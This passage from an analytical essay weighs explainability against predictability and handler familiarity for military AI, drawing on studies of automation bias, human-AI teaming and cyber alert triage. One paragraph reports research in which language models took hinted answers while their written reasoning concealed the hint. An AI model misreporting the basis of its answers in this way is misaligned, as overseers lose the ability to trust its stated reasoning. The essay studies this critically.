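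The objection weakens when people have more time. The analyst with the suspicious laptop may have several minutes, and the planner ordering pumps may have days. Both can read a full page and check it against other records, so an explanation's length matters much less to them than its accuracy.

Wood also fears that forces will be tempted to train people less if systems can explain themselves. Commanders may assume that someone trained on one system can move to a similar one and rely on its explanations, a belief Wood calls "one training fits all". They may also assume that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can oversee a system without knowing it well, or treat explainability as a formality before fielding. Wood names no force that has done this, so it remains a prediction about how institutions behave. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for both explanations and thorough training in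 the same policy, so the two can coexist at least on paper.

He therefore considers explanations most useful before and after a mission, when engineers are training a system or looking for the cause of unwanted behaviour. The arcade-game player that had memorised its moves fits this account, since its developers were the ones who needed the explanation.

The case of the USS *Vincennes* supports this argument less clearly. Wood argues that explainable software would not have saved the 290 people aboard the airliner, and he adds poor communication between units to the commonly cited causes. But a display clearly showing that the airliner was not descending would have given the crew a reason to doubt the identification. Such a display could count as either an explanation, which would support the case for explainability, or the better teaming Wood favors.

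### The dog and its handler

Wood supports his case by comparing AI to military working animals. A combat assault dog trains for a long time with a handler, who learns to predict it well although nobody can read its mind. The dog may still act unexpectedly, so the handler must recognise when that is likely and respond. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. A good handler also knows which situations reliably make the dog misbehave, and therefore where not to use it. Wood wants people to work with opaque AI in the same way, with a dedicated handler for each system or small group of linked systems.

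Wood illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy, whose sniffing he sorts into six kinds. Faster, more frantic sniffing means Buddy knows there is food nearby, which could be poisonous, so Wood puts him on the leash. A stranger who had learned only that rule would have to ask "faster than what?" Wood concludes that an explanation is little use to someone who does not know the dog's normal behaviour. He adds that an animal psychologist may understand better why dogs act as they do, yet predict this dog's behaviour far less well than its handler can.

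The example supports his point about normal behaviour, but reasons play a larger role in it than he admits. His six kinds of sniffing are largely reasons to sniff, such as food, another dog or the search for a place to relieve itself, and he writes that the reason affects what he has to do. He cannot explain how the dog's brain works, but he understands the dog's motives well enough for practical purposes, partly because people know hunger and curiosity from their own lives. The drone operator cannot assume anything comparable about image-recognition software, which may respond to a pattern of pixels that she would never notice.

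Wood (2026) also qualifies the claim about familiarity in a footnote to *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He concedes that the trust familiarity creates may not lead directly to good predictions, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He adds that owners do not always predict their pets' behavior well, though they can sense when something is wrong. A handler may therefore trust a system she knows well and still misjudge what it will do.

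### Where the comparison breaks down

A dog's habits usually change slowly, but an update can change software overnight. Suppose the drone operator has learned over 200 flights that her aircraft slows before it turns. An update may remove that cue, and she may not find out until she misses a turn. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining and reprogramming. A force that buys software as a service would have to secure that right in the contract.

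Software also runs in many identical copies. Much of what one handler learns about a version therefore applies to every machine that runs it, whereas a dog handler has to start again with each dog. But copies can also fail together. Suppose ten dogs each have a 1 per cent chance, independently of one another, of ignoring a command. The chance that all ten ignore it at once is 1 in 100 billion billion. If ten drones run the same software, and a false signal reaches and misleads all of them on 1 per cent of missions, all ten fail together on those missions. Wood accepts that networks can spread a failure across many platforms, and argues that this makes close supervision by handlers more important.

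Dogs and AI systems also make different kinds of errors. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, which an experienced handler can often see building up. For AI, Wood lists programming errors, bad or deliberately poisoned training data, and electronic warfare. These may produce no visible warning, and a drone that follows a false satellite signal may fly as smoothly as ever. Wood also notes that a dog's mistake is usually specific to one situation, while an AI system's mistake may point to a wider fault that needs fixing.

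Forces buy uncrewed systems partly so that they can lose machines instead of people, and a handler who becomes attached to a machine may defeat that purpose. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests that pairing the handler with the program instead of the vehicle might help, because the force could load the same program into another vehicle if the first were lost. He still expects the balance between bonding and detachment to remain a problem.

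### From users to handlers

Before Wood's articles, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argued in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, that sound data and interpretability cannot secure trust on their own. They also called for changes to training, careers and headquarters. They drew on existing literature and interviews, and examined military command as a whole.

Wood is more specific about what individual handlers should do. They should join while engineers are still training the system, learn what data it receives and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field they decide whether conditions allow its use, and they bear responsibility for the outcome. After a mission they help technicians find faults. He compares buying a finished AI system with buying a trained dog, which may not obey a stranger.

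This brings the two views closer together. A handler who has studied the training data and watched engineers correct errors knows much about why the system fails, even if she cannot trace how it produced a particular output. Wood now accepts that explanations could help someone this familiar with the system. He warns that they could also give her a false sense of security and weaken her intuition, and says only thorough research on real human-machine teams can settle the question.

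He also uses a scheme by the psychologists Malle and Ullman to separate four qualities that people mean when they call a system trustworthy. Reliability and capability concern performance, while sincerity and ethics are moral. A targeting system could find and hit enemy vehicles every time without taking account of civilians beside them. Its handler could predict its behavior perfectly and still have good reason not to use it. Predictability lets her foresee the harm, but she also needs training to know what to look for.

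Training handlers from the start is expensive. If one handler can look after five drones, a fleet of 3,000 needs 600 handlers, who would have to refamiliarise themselves with the drones after every major update. Programmes like Replicator leave little room for such training. Explanations that worked for less experienced operators would appeal to these programmes, a temptation Wood warned about in 2024.

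### One kind of system at a time

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so writers should name the kind they mean. They worry that people will hand over a grave moral decision to software that recommends targets. For a weapon that steers itself over the last stretch after losing its radio link, their concerns are mostly about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. They warn that the behaviour of a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, may be so alien that nobody can oversee it during a mission or correct it properly afterwards.

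Whether explainability matters more than predictability and training depends on the military AI system. Operators cannot act on an explanation from a weapon that has lost its communications link, so they depend on its predictability. Someone reviewing a target recommendation still has a decision to make, and an explanation may help. Both approaches could fail for a swarm whose behaviour is too strange to explain and too variable for a handler to learn.

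Predictability also depends on evidence, which suppliers do not always provide. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. They calculate that this many frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and question whether that is enough. Running time is a crude measure, since varied still images can cover far more situations than continuous film. But a crew cannot tell from the number of frames alone which weather, angles or camouflage the images included, and would need that information to predict when the missile might pick the wrong target.

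Wood and colleagues concede in the May 2026 journal version that laws may need "AI" as an umbrella term to define their scope. They also ask writers to state whether a system advises, recommends or executes. Software advises the analyst if it scores the laptop's traffic, recommends if it proposes cutting the laptop off, and executes if it cuts the laptop off itself. The analyst can use an explanation before the decision in the first two cases, but only afterwards in the third.

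### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, start from a different military relationship, that between a commander and a subordinate. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons that they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Continuous oversight slows the system down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Under mission command, which many Western forces already practise, a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the subordinate chooses how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat a machine similarly. They accept that its every action may not be predictable, and aim to set constraints and preferences that keep its choices within bounds.

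Their illustration is a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, which has partial cover. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to send him a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves when he later learns of it.

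Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the sort of initiative that a commander would expect from a good human subordinate. But the system stopped observing the commander's limit when the link failed, which was also when he could not intervene. To foresee the detour, he would have had to know how the software weighs an instruction to consult him against the purpose of saving the soldier. Such knowledge of its priorities comes close to an explanation. Hepworth and colleagues ask for transparent and explainable outputs as well as predictable operation. They add to Wood's view the point that a commander may be able to predict the limits of a system's behaviour when he cannot predict each action.

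They are also wary of comparing machines with animals. In another invented example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers start to treat it like the platoon's working dog. In fact, a quirk in how it was rewarded during training makes its software give familiar data too much weight when choosing which radio beacon to follow. A soldier who thinks the vehicle likes the sergeant will predict its movements correctly for weeks, but if the sergeant then gives her beacon to a corporal, the vehicle may follow him instead.

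### Changed conditions and repeated failures

The supply vehicle points to the most serious weakness in relying on familiarity. A wrong idea of how a system works can give correct predictions until conditions change, and in war an enemy has every reason to change them. Wood and colleagues make this point about maintenance software, which learns from past data and may be unprepared when an opponent alters the circumstances. A handler who relies on past experience may be unprepared for the same reason.

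Experience is also a slow way to learn about rare failures. If a system fails on a share *p* of missions, and each mission is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* missions is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails on average once in 100 missions, a handler has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 100 missions. The chance of seeing no failures drops below 5 per cent only after 299 missions. Handlers can pool their records to reach that number sooner, but the calculation assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same.

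Wood replies that someone who really knows a system also knows that she cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment, and will hold it back. This is sensible, but almost every military operation is new in some respect, so a handler who held the system back each time would rarely use it. To judge which changes matter, she needs some idea of what the software responds to. If she knew that it relies on a vehicle's outline, she could worry about snow and not about a new road.

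Handlers also need to know why past failures happened. If the reconnaissance drone's three unexplained turns all happened over a river at dusk, the cause could be glare in the camera or an enemy jammer on the far bank. A handler who knows only the pattern will avoid rivers at dusk. That works if the cause is glare, but if it is a jammer, the drone will fail again wherever the enemy moves the jammer. Wood accepts that handlers should know why things went wrong, which is one reason he wants them present when technicians look for faults. An investigation the next day can provide that explanation, so the need for it does not show that the operator needs an explanation on her screen during the flight.

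### Evidence that could decide between the views

A trial could compare four groups of operators using the same system. Two groups would spend months with it, including during its training, and two would get a short course. One group in each pair would also receive explanations. Before each run, the operators would predict what the system would do and decide whether to let it proceed. The researchers would test them first in familiar conditions, then in new ones, after a software update, and against an opponent who manipulates the inputs.

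If the experienced operators did equally well with and without explanations in all these conditions, the result would support Wood. If those with explanations did better once the conditions changed, it would support the view that missing explanations are a barrier even for trained people. Explanations might also raise operators' confidence without improving their decisions, which would confirm Wood's fear of false security. In the StarCraft II experiment by Druce and colleagues, only explanations brought a significant improvement. The experiment is a small step towards such a trial, and its result counts against relying on familiarity alone, but its players had about an hour to learn the helper's behaviour, while Wood's handlers would have months.

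Forces could answer other parts of the dispute from their own records. They could compare training hours before and after adopting explainable systems to see whether they cut training, as Wood predicts. They could also check logs of the time between an alert and the last moment to act to see how often operators could have read an explanation. Investigators could count how often a failure recurred when nobody had told the handler what caused the earlier one.

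## Whether explanations are accurate and improve decisions

An explanation's usefulness to an operator depends partly on whether it accurately describes the software and partly on what she does with it. She may ignore an accurate explanation or be persuaded by a false one. Computer scientists can study accuracy without users by comparing explanations with the model they are supposed to describe. Studying the effect on decisions requires experiments with people, which researchers have done far less often.

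### The husky and the flute

The husky and flute heat maps that Wood cites appear in a well-known critique of explainable AI, Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The paper shows a photograph of a husky with two maps of the parts of the image that the software used. The map of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

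The second map shows that the first is not evidence that the software recognised the dog by its face, although someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that it had. The maps mark which part of the image the software used, but not how it used it. Rudin adds that such maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same whichever label the map is meant to explain. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. A drone operator who sees a heat map over a vehicle labelled "tank" should therefore ask for the map for "tractor" as well. If the two match, neither helps her judge whether the label is right.

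Rudin also argues that any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model in every case would make that model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one output in ten, and the user doesn't know which one. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That goes too far for an engineer looking for broad faults, who can learn a lot from explanations that are right nine times in ten. The argument is stronger for an operator assessing a single alert, and the mismatches may also cluster in unusual cases, where she most needs help.

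An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the simple model could approximate the scores by using race as a stand-in for age and criminal history.

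The same could happen to the planner with the 40 pumps. Suppose the forecasting model relies on aircraft age, and the oldest aircraft happen to be in the desert. A surrogate may then give "desert posting" as the reason for the order. If the force later sends new aircraft to the desert, the planner will expect demand to rise, but the model will not forecast a rise.

### When two attributions disagree

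Two feature attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently without either making a mistake. Suppose the model that scores the laptop's traffic uses the hour of the login, the volume of data sent out, and the number of files copied. The baseline score is 0.10, and the late login adds 0.30. The data volume and the file count are signs of the same event, so whichever is added first raises the score by 0.50 and the other then adds nothing. The total is 0.90, as before.

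| Method | Login hour | Volume sent | Files copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input and keep the other two | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one input to the baseline | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An analyst who sees only the first row will think that the copying played no part in the alert, while one who sees only the second will think it mattered most. The Shapley value ranks the login first only because it splits the credit for the copying between two inputs. Each row is a correct answer to a different question about the model, and an analyst can easily misread a row if the screen doesn't state the question.

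Researchers often check attributions with a deletion test. They replace the inputs one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and record how quickly the model's score falls. A steep fall suggests that the model does depend on the inputs ranked highest. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of test on their drone alerts.

In the laptop example, deleting the inputs in the Shapley order (login, volume, files) changes the score from 0.90 to 0.60 after one deletion, 0.60 after two and 0.10 after three. The order from the second row (volume, files, login) gives 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. The Shapley order looks more faithful after one deletion, but the other order looks more faithful after two. Their averages over all three deletions are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47. A faithfulness score can therefore depend on how many inputs the researchers chose to remove.

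Deletion can also create cases that never occur, such as 4,000 copied files with no data sent. The model was not trained on such cases, so its score may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the volume of data sent mattered. Deleting the same number of inputs at random provides a useful control. An attribution that does no better than random deletion is worthless, though doing better is a low standard.

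### Interpretable models as the remedy

Rudin argues that high-stakes work should use interpretable models, which supply their own faithful explanations, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha reported that DARPA's teams faced this tension, and the agency's call for proposals included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart plots no data and has no units on either axis.

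She claims that the loss in accuracy is often negligible for structured data, meaning tables in which each column represents something recognisable, such as age or number of past failures. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. Because the team could understand the models' results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved performance significantly. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful inputs.

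Her other main example is a list of three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a form of 130 entries contains at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

A short model leaves less room for such mistakes, and its readers can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The three rules leave it out too, but anyone who reads them can see that. The missing data on the evacuation in Shinghal's example was the same kind of gap.

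Interpretable models are harder to build when the data are images, sound or ordinary language, because a single pixel or moment of sound means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She thinks engineers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy, but nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a camouflaged vehicle. Her remedy therefore suits parts forecasts and alerts computed from login records much better than the analysis of drone images.

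Rudin's evidence comes largely from health care, criminal justice and energy, where nobody is trying to defeat the model as an enemy would. An intruder who learns that a rule flags transfers above two gigabytes will send slightly less. An opponent can find an opaque model's weaknesses by trial and error, but he can find those of a readable rule just by reading a copy. A force that uses a readable rule therefore has to protect it or change it often. The force may also have trouble buying one, since Rudin sees no business model for a supplier whose product is three simple rules.

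### The reasons a language model gives

No short list of rules can replace a large language model, and the explanations these models write read well whether or not they are true. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If that text already contains a verdict, a plausible justification is a likely continuation, regardless of how the model calculated the verdict. ChatGPT produced its reasons this way in the experiment on deceptive reviews.

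Newer models write out their working before they answer. This working is more likely to reflect the real reason for the answer, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer, but it can still omit the factor that decided the answer. Researchers tested this in 2025 by planting hints in exam questions, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. The models often switched to the hinted answer but gave other reasons for it in their working and never mentioned the hint.

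Users can run a simple version of this test themselves. Suppose the planner tells a language model that he expects to need about 40 pumps, and it recommends 40, giving the flying hours as the reason. He can start a new session with the same data and write 15 instead. If the model now recommends 15 and gives the same reason, his guess decided the answer. One trial could be chance, because these models' answers vary from run to run, so he should repeat the test a few times.

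An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if someone can check it. If the laptop alert comes with the explanation that no technician was on shift, the analyst can check the duty roster and act on what she finds. It makes little difference to her decision that the score actually came from the hour of the login. For a single decision, a checkable explanation may therefore be more useful than a faithful one that the user can't check. Faithfulness matters much more to an engineer who wants to know when the model will fail, or to an operator who has to predict its next output.

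### How rarely researchers ask people

Developers of explanation methods seldom test them on the people they are meant to help. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 and found that 128 had tested their method with people, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

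The true share is probably higher than 0.7 per cent, because the search would miss a paper that ran an experiment but did not use one of the expected phrases in its abstract. The search also left out workshop papers and work in other languages. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which one in five had tested with users. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 30, so 0.7 per cent is only a rough estimate. By either figure, most methods reach potential buyers without evidence that they help users.

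Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and in many the participants were students rather than the pilots, doctors or security analysts the method was intended for. In some tests, participants only said whether they thought the system was explainable, or chose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

Questions like these measure opinions, which are only one of the outcomes that matter. Felt trust is how much people say they trust a system. Understanding is whether they can describe or predict its behaviour, reliance is how often they follow it, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. These outcomes can change independently. The analyst in the earlier example agreed with the software on most alerts without becoming any more accurate.

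Felt trust is the easiest of the four to raise. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), participants reviewed loan applications with advice from software. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 when participants could question the software. One program was right about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 65 per cent, but participants were more accepting of even the less accurate one when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. A military buyer who saw only the trust ratings might therefore choose an interface that made people too accepting of a poor system. The study had only 15 participants across four conditions, so it can only illustrate this problem.

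Self-reported understanding has a similar weakness. Suh and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design. Asking people to predict the system's next output is a better test, and it measures the ability DARPA hoped explanations would improve.

### The average effect on accuracy

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. The meta-analysis puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

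People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended heavily on which was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the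 AI's advice is wrong.

If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would have been right on 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. With perfectly appropriate reliance on the AI, people would have reached those figures. The bird group came close, but the review group was less accurate than the AI alone. Explanations are supposed to close that gap by helping people see which advice to reject.

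Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, providing explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. They suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to both and more to how they divide work between people and machines.

This is strong evidence that explanations don't generally help, though they may help in some cases. The experiments varied widely, and an average near zero could result from explanations exposing errors in some cases and making them more convincing in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to check. Many participants were online workers or students with no stake in the outcome.

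Comparing the human-AI team with whichever of the two performs better alone also matters less where law or policy requires a person to decide. A force in that position needs to know whether its staff do better with the AI than without it, and on average people do. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this as a legitimate measure when full automation is not an option.

### Experts with time to check

A small later study with professionals had a more favourable result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight people whose job is to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings of sleeping patients. Each person marked about twelve hours of recordings in total, some without help, some with an AI that only flagged events, and some with a version that also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and feature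 attributions. The AI's suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the person had finished a first pass.

When the AI checked finished work, explanations improved median performance by about 30 per cent, but this took longer. Most participants preferred having help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The more transparent version combined several kinds of information, so the attributions may not have caused the benefit. Kraft and colleagues also used two standards of correctness. The AI had been trained on one of them, the clinical standard, so participants could improve on it simply by agreeing with the AI more often. Answering before seeing the advice is still a plausible reason for the benefit, because someone who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the advice. A military analyst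 reviewing yesterday's imagery could work this way, but the operator of a turning drone could not.

Kraft and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In some, explanations made people worse at spotting the AI's errors. In a 2021 study, people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think first. A 2023 study of clinicians found that explanations helped the less experienced most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. That last result only partly fits Wood's view that training can replace an explanation, because those clinicians were experienced in medicine, while Wood's handlers would be experienced with a particular system.

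### Identifying aircraft

Experiments on security tasks have mostly studied reliance without testing explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by features such as the shape of the wing tip, practised five times, then judged ten more under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. After most judgements, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

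People who knew the least about AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too readily. Few people scored at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

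Some of the advice was right, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with more background. General knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people choose which advice to take, even if nobody explains the particular output.

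Reading that the system was extensively tested made people, on average, less than 2 percentage points more likely to switch to AI advice. This is weak support for the idea that users will rely on a track record in place of an explanation, although a single sentence about testing is a poor substitute for a real track record.

### Cadets and serving personnel

Three years after that survey, West Point cadets did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1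 per cent.

These percentages appear to include every easier round with AI advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four in nine carried AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 reported in the paper. The 44 per cent therefore probably includes people who agreed with the advice from the start and had nothing to change. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the share who followed it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets still did better, but the figures are weaker evidence of how often either group unreasonably rejected good advice.

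Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the survey in 2025, when people knew far more about AI than the civilians did in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The cadets switched more often when they read that a system was well tested, while the matched civilians showed no significant difference. A force that relied on test results to guide its operators would want this response.

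Real systems might produce more automation bias than this experiment did. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors from automation bias when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A cadet who has watched a system succeed for six months may check its advice less carefully than one who has just started using it.

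Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were cadets, not serving officers, and none of them saw an explanation. The earlier military studies they discuss dealt mainly with attitudes, such as how far officers and cadets trust AI in principle. Very few experiments have given serving personnel a realistic task with and without explanations, so both sides of the dispute have to rely largely on studies of civilians.

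Accidents are also used as evidence, but the same accident can support opposite lessons. Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, because Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overrode it. Puscas blames the disaster on overconfidence in Aegis. The crew may have trusted the system in general but misread what it showed them. A single case cannot show how often people wrongly reject a machine or trust it too much.

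### Learning from delayed results

Each judgement in the aircraft task was separate from the others. Commanders usually make a series of decisions and learn the result at the end, which makes it harder to tell which piece of advice was bad. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem using a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide. The analysis covers 26 people, all with experience of playing video games, who each played six games in the study.

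The timing of the defence had the largest effect on the score. Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser tended to send them immediately and together. Players who lost should therefore have overridden that adviser more often. Instead, many who had attacked early left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack in the next game, which affected the score much less. After good results, they mostly did not change when they attacked.

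Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision, and often the wrong adviser. They acknowledge that the strategy they treat as best is the one that scored highest in these games, and that they have not proved it is the best. They also have not yet analysed the players' reasoning. A player may have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, a sensible reaction to a loss even if it did not address the cause.

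The finding suggests that experience alone may not teach operators what a system will do. These players practiced over six games, but they could not tell from the final score which decisions had lost them the game. Wood's handlers would have technicians to help them trace faults. Without that help, more practice might only strengthen a wrong belief.

Explaining each recommendation as it arrived might not have helped either, because a player who knew why to send three aircraft now would still not know how that choice would affect the game four minutes later. Half of the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh do not report whether the score changed those players' decisions. They propose feedback that shows how much each decision contributed to the result. With such feedback, a player could replay a lost game, launch the defenders two minutes later, and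 see whether the carrier survives.

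## Cyber defence: alerts and automated responses

Armed forces can defend a network with AI that alerts an analyst, who decides how to respond, or with AI that responds by itself, for example by removing malware or by disconnecting or rebuilding a machine.

### Why most alerts are false

An intrusion detector represents each connection or login as a row of numbers, such as the hour, duration and volume of data sent, and calculates a score from that row. The detector in the drone-alert study by Nguyen and colleagues uses XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the row, such as whether the transfer exceeded two gigabytes, and raises or lowers the total slightly. If the total passes a threshold, the software issues an alert. The detector is opaque because it uses so many trees.

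Attacks are so rare that even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a base's network carries 100,000 connections a day, of which 20 belong to intruders. The detector catches 95 per cent of the intrusions and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless connections. The analysts receive 19 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an alert has a 1.9 per cent chance of being real. In general, if a share *π* of connections are attacks, and the detector flags a share *r* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless connections, the chance that an alert is real is

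$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching all 20 intrusions would raise this chance only to 2.0 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent. Engineers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more intrusions.

The problem is less extreme in practice but still serious. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical company security centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over 51 per cent of them false, and some studies put the false share at 60 to 80 per cent. Analysts who see so many false alerts have good reason to expect the next one to be false. In the example, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 98 per cent of the time but miss every intrusion.

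### What an analyst needs beyond a score

To find the few real alerts, the analyst needs evidence that the detector did not have. Suppose she checks the duty roster for each alert and finds that ten of the 19 real alerts and ten of the 1,000 false ones involve an account whose owner was off duty. The chance of an intrusion is 50 per cent for these alerts, compared with 1.9 per cent for all alerts. A feature attribution could, at most, have prompted her to check the roster.

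Research on security centres supports this emphasis on context. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reviews interviews and similar studies in which analysts reported receiving too many alerts, of uneven quality and with too little context. It adds that designers often assume a model's output or explanation is enough, and that few experiments have tested how different displays affect an analyst's decision to escalate an alert. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents a tool that selects the context most relevant to each intrusion alert. Its developers tested it with non-experts and left experiments with real analysts for future work.

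An analyst also needs to know what to do about a real alert. *Cutting the Fuse* criticises detectors that correctly flag an attack but list thousands of files and processes without showing which to block. It cites a review that recommends narrowing the evidence to the smallest set of paths through the system that accounts for the attack. This set would both explain the alert and guide the response. The hardest cases involve attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands, because their activity looks statistically normal.

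### The drone-network study

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is one of the few to test explanations of alerts from a drone network. They trained their detector on data that combined network traffic with the drones' movements, and it assigned 81 per cent of test cases to the right category. The 57 participants formed three equal groups. One had no explanations, one had a dashboard of explanations, and one had a chat interface that drew on the same explanations. After a short tutorial and a practice trial, all participants audited the same 20 alerts. The detector had been right about 14 of them.

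The researchers chose the alerts so that the detector's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, including some high-confidence verdicts that were wrong and low-confidence ones that were right. This forced participants to look at the evidence, but it also removed a cue that can be useful when a detector's confidence tracks its accuracy.

The last two columns of this table concern a check on the statistics:

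| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat | Reported *H* | Approximate *H* for 57 people |
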